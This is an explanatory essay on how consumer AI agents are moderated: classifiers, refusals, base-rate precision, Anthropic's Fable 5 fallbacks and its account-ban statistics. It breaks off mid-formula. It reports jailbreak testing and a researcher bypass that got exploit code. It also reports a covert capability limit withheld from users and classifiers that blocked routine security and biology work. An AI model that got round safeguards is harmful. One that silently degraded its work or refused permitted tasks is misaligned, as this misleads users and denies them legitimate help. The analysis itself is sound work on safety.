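# Content moderation of consumer AI agents used by millions of people

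## What moderating an AI agent involves

Content moderation means setting rules for what people may do on an online service, finding users who break them, and responding to the violations. Social networks have long moderated posts, photos and videos. Companies that offer AI systems to the public now also moderate the requests people type, the replies they get and, increasingly, the actions the systems take for them.

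An AI agent is an AI system that answers questions and also carries out tasks with tools and accounts, such as sending messages or buying things. The provider is the company that runs the agent and sets its rules. OpenAI, the provider of ChatGPT, sells consumer agents called "dots". OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, an announcement of 2 December 2026, gives everyday examples of their work. In one, someone buys a television that goes on sale for $300 less a few weeks later. The dot finds the new price, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the owner approves. Other dots watch apartment listings or rearrange volunteers' shifts. OpenAI wants dots to help before anyone asks.

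The assistants that contain such agents have very large audiences. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in September, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). More than 100 million of its users pay, according to *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a December report by the Chinese news site DoNews that cites Bloomberg. Google's Gemini app grew from 650 million monthly users to more than a billion in the year to October 2026, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. Meta claimed a billion monthly users for Meta AI in May 2025 and has given no total since, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. Anthropic publishes no user count for Claude, but the same article gives two outside estimates: 245 million monthly users in May 2026, from the analytics firm Sensor Tower, and 157 million on mobile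 in August, from Similarweb. EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* forecast that 5.4% of US internet users would use Claude weekly in 2026, compared with 30% for ChatGPT and 21.8% for Gemini.

These numbers are hard to compare because a weekly count is stricter than a monthly one, and companies' own totals can be well above outside estimates. For May 2026, Google announced 900 million Gemini users, while Sensor Tower found 662 million. The numbers also include people who only ask questions, so the number who let an assistant act for them must be smaller. OpenAI offers dots on paid plans, and Veiga (2026) reported in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* that Meta's separate personal agent, Muse, had a little over 10 million accounts in the United States and Canada by October. Even this smaller group generates far more activity than any staff could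 read.

### How an agent differs from a social network

Most methods for moderating AI agents come from social networks. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler et al., 2026) reports that platforms find child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and terrorist propaganda with hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. Against hate and harassment, they rely mostly on user reports and on classifiers, which are programs that label a request, reply or account as allowed or not, usually by giving it a score. For a long time, platforms mostly waited for a complaint before taking a post down.

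People rarely report private conversations. Anyone who sees a post threatening a classmate can report it, but a conversation with an agent usually involves only one person, who may have something to hide, or may be in trouble and not thinking about reporting anything. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* describes a way to report another person's ChatGPT conversation, but only after that person has shared it. The provider therefore has to find nearly all problematic content itself by running software over conversations that people regard as private.

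The material is also less repetitive than on a social network, where bad content spreads largely through copying and copies are easy to catch. Kelley and colleagues give the example of an industry body, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, whose shared database held over 2.3 million hashes in early 2024, covering about 408,000 distinct images, videos and texts. Once a moderator has judged an item, every platform that uses the database can act on the copies. A model writes each reply afresh, so hash matching helps with the files that users upload but hardly at all with the model's replies.

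In other respects, the provider of an agent is better placed than a social network. An essay on social media in the magazine Logic explains that platforms carry far too much content for moderators to examine each item before it appears. Moderators can't examine every reply from an agent either, but the provider's computers must process each request before the agent replies, so it is easy to add an automatic check at that stage. The provider can also retrain the agent, which a social network cannot do with its users. This control also means that a harmful reply is the provider's own product, and the provider cannot say that someone else posted it.

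Moderation also has to cover an agent's actions, and checking their wording may not help much. A refund request reads the same whether or not the customer bought the television, and any evidence of fraud would be in the shop's records. Timing also matters more, because a payment or a message to a stranger takes effect at once, whereas deleting a post after an hour still prevents later readers from seeing it. Asking the user to approve each step, as OpenAI does with the refund, protects the user from the agent's mistakes but doesn't protect other people from a user who means harm.

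### The layers

Providers therefore combine several checks that use different information. OpenAI describes its checks in its help page on problematic content and in *Transparency & content moderation*, last updated in May 2026. Other companies may build theirs differently. To see what each check does, suppose a man asks his agent to message forty elderly strangers, posing each time as a grandson who has lost his phone and needs money.

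Moderation starts with the usage policy, the provider's published rules on what users may do with the agent. The people who write it set rules for whole categories of use in advance, without time pressure or knowledge of the individual user. They alone decide what counts as harm, and everyone after them applies that definition to particular cases. Fraud is easy to classify, but a novelist's request for help creating a convincing fraudster is harder. Every error rate at later stages depends on how the policy writers classify such requests.

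The next part of moderation is training the model. Kelley and colleagues list some methods, from improving the training data to correcting the model's behaviour afterwards. The visible result is the refusal, in which the model itself declines a request. The model works with the whole conversation and, unlike a filter, can help in part. For example, it can explain how the grandson trick works without writing the messages. But it has only the man's word for who he is, and it ordinarily has no record of what he tried yesterday from another account. If he says the messages are for a play, it may well write them. Getting round a model's safeguards with prompts like this is called jailbreaking.

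Classifiers on requests and replies are there partly for that situation. OpenAI runs automated tools over prompts, replies and uploads, and says that a hit typically leads to a warning or a block, sometimes with a bar on sharing the chat. A separate classifier checks the finished reply without the twenty minutes of conversation about the play, and a script for defrauding grandparents looks much the same however the man obtained it. Real systems are more elaborate than one program with one score. But a classifier of this kind cannot find harm in a text that contains none, such as "Hi Gran, I've got a new number".

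Only account-level monitoring reveals that an agent has sent forty similar messages to forty strangers in one afternoon. The provider looks for patterns across days and accounts, such as the same opening line used repeatedly or one payment card shared by six users. Kelley and colleagues list account-based classifiers among the common defences against scams on existing platforms. The weakness of this monitoring is delay, because a pattern appears only after several events, and by then some of the forty strangers will have replied.

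In human review, trained staff read flagged conversations. They can distinguish a play from a fraud more reliably than is possible with a score alone, and they may recognise a new trick that no rule covers yet. They can also escalate a case to more senior reviewers, a parent or trusted contact, or the police. They read only conversations that a classifier flags or someone complains about, so they miss everything else that the software lets through.

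If the reviewers conclude that the man broke the rules, the provider chooses a sanction. OpenAI lists warnings, limits on sharing, restricted access and account termination, and says that it weighs legal requirements, the severity of the violation and any earlier violations. On its help page, OpenAI says it bans ChatGPT users only for "egregious behavior" in "a very limited set of circumstances". The provider can also learn about the man from how he responds to a sanction, since someone who misread the rules will probably stop after a warning, while a professional will probably open a new account.

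An appeal is a user's request to have a ban or other sanction reviewed. It is the first point at which the man's own explanation counts for much. Perhaps he trains bank customers to recognise fraud, and the forty are volunteers. OpenAI takes appeals by email or through its support pages and promises to reverse an action if the appeal succeeds. But it says only that it "may" notify users of the reasons, and a person who does not know what he is accused of will argue badly. Appeals reveal harmless use that the provider wrongly flagged, blocked or punished (false positives), but not harmful use that it missed (false negatives), because a fraudster whose messages went out has no reason to appeal.

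The last layer is reporting to outsiders. Police officers or a bank may hold facts that no provider has, such as an earlier complaint against the same man or a transfer from one of the forty. In the United States, CSAM reports go to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which received over 20 million reports in 2024 from online services of all kinds, according to Kelley and colleagues. Errors do the most harm at this layer, because a wrong report can give the police an innocent person's name, while a wrong warning only irritates the user for a moment.

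### Why rare harms are hard to catch

How well the human layers work depends on how much the classifiers send them, which depends on how rare the harm is, a factor no provider controls. The base rate is the share of all use that is harmful before any filtering. Precision is the share of flagged items that are actually harmful.

Suppose people hold 1 billion conversations a day with an agent and 1 in 100,000 is dangerous. Suppose also that a classifier catches 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, and that each reviewer checks 200 flags a day. The second column of figures shows the same calculation for a classifier with a tenth as many false alarms.

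| | 0.1% of harmless conversations flagged | 0.01% flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous conversations a day | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Caught | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| Missed | 500 | 500 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | about 1,000,000 | about 100,000 |
| Precision | about 0.9% | about 8.7% |
| Reviewers needed | about 5,000 | about 550 |

A classifier that is right about 95% of the dangerous conversations and 99.9% of the harmless ones sounds excellent. Yet more than 99 of every 100 flags it raises are mistakes. With *b* for the base rate, *r* for the share of dangerous conversations caught and *f* for the share of harmless ones flagged, the general rule is

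precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

When *b* is as small as 0.00001, harmless conversations outnumber dangerous ones so heavily that even a tiny *f* makes most flags false alarms. For half of the flags to be right, *f* would have to fall to about the size of *rb*, or roughly one false alarm in 105,000 harmless conversations. Raising *r* from 95% to 99% would find 400 more dangerous conversations a day but raise precision only slightly, to just under 1%. If 1 conversation in 1,000 were dangerous, the same classifier would have a precision of about 49%. So a tool that works reasonably well on something common, like spam, can be nearly useless for detecting plans for murder, even with identical error rates.

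The table's 95% catch rate for the better classifier is optimistic. The easiest way to reduce false alarms is to raise the score needed to flag a conversation, but that normally means missing more dangerous ones. If the classifier caught only 80% of dangerous conversations, the provider would miss 2,000 a day instead of 500.

A very large company could afford 5,000 reviewers; Meta had 66,775 employees at the end of September, Veiga notes. The quality of their work is a bigger worry. A reviewer who checks 200 flags in an eight-hour day has under two and a half minutes for each, and in the first column about two of the 200 are real, so attention would probably drift. *Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale*, published in *Big Data & Society*, objects that companies present automation as a necessity forced on them by size, when it is unclear that they should automate moderation even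 if they could do it effectively. For an agent with this many users, any first pass has to be automatic, because reading all billion conversations would take five million people. But whether a person checks each flag before anything happens to the user is the provider's choice, and it depends on money and speed.

Because dangerous conversations are rare, it is also hard to count the ones the classifier misses. In the example, the classifier passed about 999 million conversations, of which 500 were dangerous, or about one in two million. Reviewers who read a random million of these would spend 5,000 working days and more likely than not find no dangerous ones. A provider can therefore know its false positives fairly well from review and appeals but have only a vague idea of its false negatives.

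How accurate moderation must be depends on what happens after a flag. If a service handled a billion conversations a day and issued a million needless warnings, a user who holds one conversation a day would get such a warning about once every three years. Needless bans at the same rate would eventually leave the service with few users. This may be partly why OpenAI routinely issues warnings and blocks but says it rarely bans users.

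### Masnick's claim

Pessimism about moderation at this scale is older than AI agents. In 2019 Mike Masnick, who writes the technology-policy blog Techdirt, argued that content moderation at scale "is impossible to do well". *Masnick's Impossibility Theorem* takes its name from the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting systems, though Masnick admitted that he had not formalised it. He meant that moderation will always frustrate very large groups of people and will never match anyone's idea of the right level. He did not conclude that companies should give up or that they could not improve.

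He gave three reasons. First, people who posted something thought it belonged there, so they will resent its removal. Second, moderation depends on judgement and context, which rules for millions of cases cannot supply. When he and his colleagues presented eight cases at a conference of moderation specialists, the specialists did not agree unanimously on any of them. Third, even a small error rate produces many mistakes at scale. Facebook users were uploading 350 million photos a day, so 99.9% accuracy would still have meant 350,000 mistakes daily.

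The resentment carries over to agents in a weaker form, because a blocked reply has no human author to offend and the user who wanted it can often rephrase and try again. Bans provoke it at full strength, particularly among people who keep their work or correspondence in the account. Masnick's preferred remedy, giving users more of the controls, suits private conversations fairly well if the only person at risk is a competent adult, but not if the user is a child or is the source of the danger.

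His point about context now holds only in part. A moderator in 2019 might have a single post and a rulebook, while a language model used as a classifier can take in the entire conversation. Still, the facts that settle a case often lie outside the conversation, as they do with the forty grandparents. Better software also does not remove the disagreement among specialists, and that disagreement makes it hard to measure precision, the share of flagged content that is truly harmful. If competent reviewers split over one flag in ten, nobody can measure precision to within several points.

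The argument from scale applies almost unchanged to AI agents, except that accuracy is the wrong measure for rare harms. In the example of a billion conversations, a classifier that never flagged anything would miss all 10,000 harmful ones each day and still be 99.999% accurate, with a hundredth of the errors that Masnick's 99.9% allows.

An agent's mistakes happen in private conversations, so one part of Masnick's argument does not apply to agents. He expected reporters to look for a platform's mistakes and find plenty, since anyone could see the posts. Outsiders mostly learn of an agent's mistake when the user publishes it, a victim complains or a court orders the records handed over.

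## Filtering requests and replies: Claude Fable 5

The filters on Claude Fable 5 are easier to study than most because the user sees a notice when one is triggered. Anthropic released the model to the public on 9 June 2026. On the same day, it gave a small group of vetted organisations Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed. Anthropic had concluded that the model's skill at hacking and research biology could give attackers help they would not find with a search engine. It therefore added classifiers to Fable 5. When one flags a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback.

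At launch, the classifiers covered cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model. Fortune (2026) reported that when users asked for help building rival frontier models, Fable still answered, but Anthropic held back some of its ability without telling them. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics objected that a tool should either do what someone asks or admit that it won't. Anthropic soon gave way, replacing the hidden limit with an ordinary fallback on 11 June, according to the changelog in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.

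In Anthropic's early data, fewer than 5% of sessions included a fallback from Fable. The average would be the same whether every user had a fallback in one of every twenty sessions or one user in twenty had one in every session. The loudest complaints came from a few professions, so people in those professions probably had most of the fallbacks.

According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, which covers all versions up to Fable 5.2, when a classifier flags a request in the apps, Claude reruns it on an Opus model, shows a notice and labels the reply with that model's name. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back, which may trigger the same classifier again if the original request is still in the conversation. Users can turn off automatic switching, and a flag then pauses the conversation instead. Developers who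 connect to Claude directly get no fallback unless they set one up.

The classifiers also check everything the model reads, including web pages, files, stored memories and material from connected accounts. Someone who asks an agent to summarize the week's email could therefore trigger the cybersecurity filter because of a newsletter they never opened.

### From written rules to a classifier

Fable 5's classifiers extend a method that Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic published in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The method starts with a constitution, a document in ordinary language that lists what the classifier should allow, such as a recipe for mustard, and what it should block, such as a recipe for mustard gas. A language model then writes large numbers of sample requests and replies for each item, including harmless ones on related subjects. Software varies the samples by translating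 them, rephrasing them or adding disguises that attackers often use. The researchers then train classifiers on the labelled samples. One checks the request, and another checks the reply as the main model produces it and can cut it off.

Real requests for help with weapons are rare, so invented ones provide far more training material. Written rules are also fairly quick to change. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that in the summer of 2026 the company took several weeks to rewrite the biology constitution with more detailed exemptions for harmless uses, consult experts, generate new training data and retrain the classifier.

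Sharma and colleagues tested an early version by paying outsiders to attack it. In an estimated 3,000 hours of trying, none of the testers found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that would get detailed answers to most of a set of forbidden questions. But that version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A later version cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written attacks from 86% to 4.4%. It raised refusals on real Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

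Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) addresses a weakness in checking requests and replies separately. An attacker can make a harmful reply look harmless to anyone who has not seen the request. The newer system therefore scores the reply together with the conversation that led to it, which is more accurate but takes a lot of compute to do for every message. To reduce the computation, a simpler check screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to the more accurate classifier. The first check can be a probe, a small calculation on numbers that the main model produces while writing its reply.

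If the full check uses 100 times as much compute as the first check, and the first check sends it 2% of traffic, the average exchange takes 3 times the compute of the first check instead of 100 times. The first check can also raise many false alarms, since each one leads only to a second look. But any harmful exchange it misses never reaches the full check. Anthropic's full system used a fortieth of the compute needed to run its original combined classifier on everything, and it refused 0.05% of real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, no technique got detailed answers to all eight test questions.

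Fable 5's classifiers fired much more often than that. The rates are not directly comparable, because one counts sessions and the other counts requests, but the main reason for the difference is probably that Fable 5's classifiers covered more subjects. The earlier systems covered only a narrow set of questions about weapons. By June 2026, Anthropic was no longer sure that this was enough, because well-resourced groups might want help with risky research whose purpose no single question reveals. A filter that covers most of biology will block many harmless users even if it recognises biology perfectly.

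### The safety margin

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives another reason for the high rate. The company deliberately sets its classifiers to flag some requests that are probably harmless, a band it calls the safety margin. The margin makes it less likely that a harmful request slips through. It also limits the damage from a jailbreak, because one that shifts the boundary slightly only lets through requests inside the margin, which are probably harmless. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

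Before Anthropic launched Fable 5, outsiders spent over 1,000 hours in a paid search for universal jailbreaks and found none, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. Then Amazon researchers found a way to make the model identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality quickly, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July.

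Anthropic's tests found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. By that account, the breach stayed within the safety margin. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. It acknowledged that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

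A single reported bypass took the product off the market for nearly three weeks, while a needless fallback annoys one customer. Anthropic therefore has a strong incentive to widen the margin, and it probably has. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that when Fable 5 returned in July, many users insisted it had become less intelligent. An outside benchmark then showed that the model was unchanged and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

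### What happens after a flag

A provider has to decide which part of the exchange to check and what the user gets when the classifier flags something. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026), a July study from Microsoft and the AI company Goodfire, compared several options. Annotators wrote 1,250 English prompts about sex, hate, violence and self-harm, deliberately including many harmful ones, and GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 replied. The researchers counted an exchange as useful if the user saw a harmless and relevant reply. They repeated the comparison on 5,654 prompts from ToxicChat, a public dataset, this time with GPT-5, a different filter and AI graders.

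| | Useful, Microsoft set | Harmful reply shown, Microsoft set | Useful, ToxicChat | Harmful reply shown, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block flagged requests | 47.8% | 1.28% | 84.3% | 0.28% |
| Block flagged replies | 85.7% | 2.40% | 92.6% | 0.62% |
| Block both | 45.8% | 0.96% | 83.2% | 0.19% |
| Rewrite flagged replies | 95.0% | 2.40% | 96.0% | 0.62% |

Without a filter, users would have seen harmful replies in 3.68% of exchanges on the Microsoft set. The models already handled most harmful requests safely, so filtering requests mainly stopped exchanges in which the reply would have been safe. Compared with blocking replies alone, blocking both requests and replies kept 18 more harmful replies from users but also withheld 498 more useful ones, or about 28 for each harmful reply prevented. Losing that many useful replies is not worthwhile to prevent an insult, but it is well worth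 it to prevent a working plan for a weapon.

The study's scoring of refusals makes filters on requests look worse than they are. A model's refusal of a harmful request counts as useful if it explains why and suggests something better, but a standard block message never counts as useful. On a set with so many harmful prompts, the filter therefore loses points for blocking requests it should block. The gap between filtering requests and filtering replies is 38 points on this set and 8 on ToxicChat, though the ToxicChat comparison also uses a different model and filter.

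Hu and colleagues also warn against applying their result to agents. A filter that waits for the reply may act after the agent has used a tool, so an agent also needs checks on requests or on its actions.

For the last row of the table, a small model rewrote each flagged reply and the filter checked the new version once. On the Microsoft set, rewrites replaced 117 of 120 blocks, and human reviewers judged all 117 safe and relevant. The step took about half a second on average when a quick method sorted the flagged replies, but about 14 seconds when a large language model sorted them.

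The gain in usefulness is smaller than it sounds. The researchers read 109 rewrites closely and found that 72 were refusals, so most of these users would have received a polite explanation instead of a block message. Some rewrites on subjects close to self-harm dropped information about crisis services. Rewriting also cannot help with harmful replies that the filter never flags, so the same 30 reached users with or without rewriting.

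Anthropic passes flagged requests to a weaker model, which makes false alarms less disruptive because the user usually still gets a competent answer. But this protects people only where the danger comes from the stronger model's extra ability. Opus 4.8 can presumably write a scam message posing as someone's grandson about as well as Fable 5 can, and Anthropic leaves fraud outside the scope of its cybersecurity classifiers. The weaker model may also be easier to attack. paddo notes that in Anthropic's attack tests of Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, every successful attack ran on the fallback model.

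A provider can also allow a doubtful request and log it for later study. Logging doesn't interrupt harmless users, but it comes too late to stop the first harmful reply. Anthropic uses it alongside the classifiers and keeps all Fable traffic for 30 days, including that of business customers, partly to find attacks that spread over many requests. This reduces users' privacy, and some independent evaluators withheld their confidential test questions from Fable 5 because of the rule, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*.

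### Disagreement about what is harmful

All these percentages depend on someone's decision about which texts are harmful. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, a May 2026 study from Cisco's AI security group, Berlin and Swanda measured how much that decision varies. Providers and benchmark designers typically define a category such as harassment in a sentence or two, and readers fill the gaps themselves. When GPT-5.4 labeled the same 392 test conversations using different definitions of non-violent crime, the labels from any two definitions differed on 20.9% to 58.7% of the conversations.

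Berlin and Swanda then wrote a much longer rulebook for each category, with worked examples and rulings on borderline cases. The harassment rulebook is over 300 lines long. They gave the rulebooks to human annotators and to leading models from three companies, and counted how often three people or three models did not all agree about the user's intent.

| Category | Three people disagreed, per 1,000 | Three models disagreed, per 1,000 |
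|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

The human annotators sometimes filed conversations under only one of two neighbouring categories when they belonged in both, and flagged death threats with no identifiable target even though the rules said not to. Berlin and Swanda think that nobody can keep so many rules in mind and that annotators fall back on intuition.

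That is plausible, but agreement among the models shows only that they apply Cisco's rules consistently. Someone who rejects Cisco's ruling on abuse of a public figure, for example, will think all three models are wrong. The specialists who could not agree on Masnick's eight cases might have agreed more with a 300-line rulebook to follow, or they might have disagreed about the rules themselves.

Long rules also require a capable model. On real ChatGPT conversations, they reduced disagreement between leading models from as much as 66 per 1,000 with short definitions to under 3. Disagreement remained about ten times higher for GPT-5.4 Nano, the kind of small, cheap model a provider would like to run on every message. One way around this is to have a large model label examples and train a small classifier on them, much as Anthropic does.

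Part of the confusion comes from using one label for both the user's intent and the content of the conversation, which Berlin and Swanda score separately. A user who asks for a defamatory message about a colleague shows harmful intent even if the model refuses. But someone who asks for a summary of a forum thread may receive abusive content without meaning any harm. A provider might block the content in both cases but would want to review only the first user's account.

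A classifier is calibrated if its scores work as probabilities, so that nine in ten of the requests that score 0.9 are harmful. Calibration matters when a provider ties different responses to different scores, such as a warning at 0.5 and a block at 0.9. Even with settled labels, a classifier can rank requests correctly by danger and still give them scores that are too high or too low.

A classifier calibrated on a test set is likely to overstate the risk of real requests, because designers put a much larger share of harmful examples in test sets than real traffic contains. If a classifier is perfectly calibrated on a set where half the requests are harmful, harmful requests outnumber harmless ones by nine to one among those that score 0.9. If only 1 real request in 1,000 is harmful, the ratio of harmless to harmful requests is 999 times higher than in the test set. The odds that a request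 scoring 0.9 is harmful then fall to 9 to 999, so fewer than one in a hundred such requests would be harmful.

Berlin and Swanda allow for this by weighting their samples to match real traffic. Hu and colleagues warn that their absolute rates do not describe real use and that their ranking may not hold in other languages. Calibration is hard to define for a category like non-violent crime. If three trained people with the same rulebook disagree on 30% of the cases, it is unclear whose judgment a score of 0.9 should be checked against.

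### Biologists and security researchers

Anthropic acknowledged that many users found Fable's safeguards too broad. Rob T. Lee, head of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that Fable 5 had rerouted his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics. CSO described this as early testing. In July, Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should and should not stop, with incident response, threat hunting and log analysis among the harmless uses. If Lee's account is right, Fable 5 was rerouting ordinary defensive work that Anthropic itself considers harmless.

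Companies pay penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. Anthropic classes this work as "high-risk dual use", which Fable 5 should block. Anthropic accepts that the work is routine for security professionals and that it differs from a crime only in who does it and with whose permission. A classifier that reads only the conversation cannot check whether a tester has permission. So when Fable 5 turns away an honest penetration tester, the classifier is working as Anthropic designed it, and better training will not change the result.

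Fable 5 launched with almost all biology blocked, which affected students and patients as well as biologists. Anthropic defends the caution by pointing out that legitimate and dangerous research can involve the same steps. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic argues that a state weapons programme would know how to disguise its requests as legitimate research. It also says that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

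The August retraining reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. This mostly helped clinicians and people asking about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back, by then to the newer Opus 5, and Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology. The 85% figure doesn't show how many of the remaining fallbacks were mistakes. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally flagged dangerous material, but its announcement gives no miss rate.

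*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not test the model fully because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, said that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions.

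Anthropic had expected complaints. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Dianne Penn, one of the company's product heads, said at launch that it was being "deliberately more conservative" and that fallbacks on harmless requests should decline. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the commentator thezvi, defended the policy more bluntly, arguing that Opus 4.8 remained available on the same terms as before, so someone who dislikes falling back to it 5% of the time should compare that with using it 100% of the time.

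This is a good answer to anyone who says that Fable's release left them worse off. It is less convincing to a customer who pays twice the price of Opus and loses the better model midway through a long task. It also doesn't help a virologist, for whom the rate is much higher than 5%.

The filters became narrower for some work over the autumn. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says the model may look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user, which Fable 5 had restricted. Some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interruptions per session, according to Axios. But because Fable 5.1 was better at hacking, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin, and the safeguards still triggered more readily than those on Opus 5. In Anthropic's benchmark table, the cybersecurity safeguards lowered Fable 5.1's score on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line,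 by 5.1 points. paddo points out that the tasks affected were not about cybersecurity.

Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November and kept this arrangement. On its help page, Anthropic still tells users to expect frequent fallbacks on cybersecurity and advises professional biologists against relying on Fable. Requests about biology or frontier AI development now go to Opus 5, and offensive hacking requests go to Opus 4.8. Attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning get no answer. The page gives no current overall fallback rate.

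Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before any output is generated, including those blocked by the biology classifier, to make organised attacks on the safeguards more expensive. It says that false positives are rarest in the categories where it charges. Still, a biologist with a harmless question may pay once for the request that Fable blocked and again for the reply from Opus.

The main change for professionals by November was that they could apply for an exemption. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes expanded verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, through which organisations can apply to use Mythos. These programmes establish who is asking, which the classifier cannot do. However, they also require people who have done nothing wrong to go through paperwork and vetting, and a verified account would be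 worth stealing.

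## Banning accounts: Anthropic's published figures

A user whose account Anthropic bans by mistake loses every project and conversation in it, whereas a user affected by a classifier mistake on Fable 5 usually gets a weaker model's answer. Anthropic (2026) publishes the number of accounts banned, appeals received and bans overturned twice a year on a web page called the Transparency Hub. The table below begins with the February 2025 update, and its last two columns are calculated from the published counts.

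| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturns | Appeals per 100 bans | Overturns per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6 |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned about 63,000 accounts a day, almost eight times as many as in the previous half-year. The six-month total is roughly one ban for every 21 of the 245 million people who used Claude in May, by Sensor Tower's estimate, although some people may have opened many of the banned accounts. Users appealed about 3.5% of bans in both periods, but appeals were three times as likely to succeed in the later one. These rates are approximate, because some people appeal in the period after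 their ban and some appeal more than once.

### Why bans rose eightfold

Anthropic does not explain the rise or break the bans down by reason. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 pointed out the missing breakdown in *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), an indignant article about the figures. Outsiders can only test possible causes against the little Anthropic has published.

Claude certainly gained users, but growth alone would explain the rise in bans only if the service had eight times as many users as six months earlier. That would be extraordinary for a product that was already three years old.

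Stricter enforcement against users in unsupported countries could explain more of the increase. Anthropic offers Claude only in countries on a published list, which leaves out Russia and China. In August 2025, Anthropic named only violations of its usage policy as grounds for a ban. By January 2026, it had added violations of its terms of service and its Supported Region Policy, so the figures may not all cover the same kinds of bans. The new wording appeared with the figures for late 2025, when bans stood at 1.45 million, so the change of definition cannot explain the later jump.

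People also open fake accounts in bulk. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fake accounts to get around its regional limits and copy Claude's abilities, as Kim (2026) reported in *Anthropic Exposes 16M Query Theft Campaign by Chinese AI Labs*. About 475 operations of that size would be needed to reach 11.4 million. Spammers and resellers may well register more accounts than AI companies do, but Anthropic gives no figure for them.

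A provider can also ban more people by checking for violations more strictly. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes a set of classifiers, each a version of Claude that checks for one type of violation. If Anthropic adds a classifier or lowers the score that triggers action, bans go up even if users behave as before. Better detection of child abuse material cannot have contributed much to the increase in bans, since Anthropic sent only about 15,000 reports to NCMEC in the half-year.

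Some bans seem unrelated to what users typed. 新智元 mentions a person who lost an account 15 minutes after registering, before sending any messages. In *Users report Claude account suspensions after payment*, posted by AnthropicWHAT, a customer says that certain credit cards trigger an automatic ban. Sign-up checks like these are the natural way to stop bulk registration and could produce millions of bans quickly, so fake accounts are probably a large part of the rise.

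Fake accounts are unlikely to explain the whole increase in bans, because appeals rose almost as fast as bans. If the extra ten million bans had fallen on fake accounts that nobody cared about, appeals would have stayed near 52,000, or about 0.5% of bans. Either real people made up about the same share of banned accounts as before, or the operators of fake accounts have started to appeal in bulk, which is possible because a language model can write the appeals.

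### How many bans are wrong

Neither the success rate of appeals nor the share of bans overturned measures the share of bans that were wrong. 新智元 took the low success rate as a sign that Anthropic would rather ban ten thousand people wrongly than let one offender through. A defender of the company could point out that it overturned only 42,000 of 11.4 million bans, or 0.4%.

The 0.4% leaves out everyone who was wrongly banned and did not get the account back. Many people who used a free account twice will not bother to appeal, and others will open a new account instead. The 10.6% covers only people who appealed, who are not a random sample of the banned, and it also depends on how well Anthropic handles appeals. A reviewer who has only the signals that triggered the ban may repeat the mistake.

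Suppose that Anthropic overturns only bans that really were wrong. If *a* is the share of wrongly banned users who appeal, and *s* is the share of their appeals that succeed, then

wrongful bans = overturns / (*a* × *s*).

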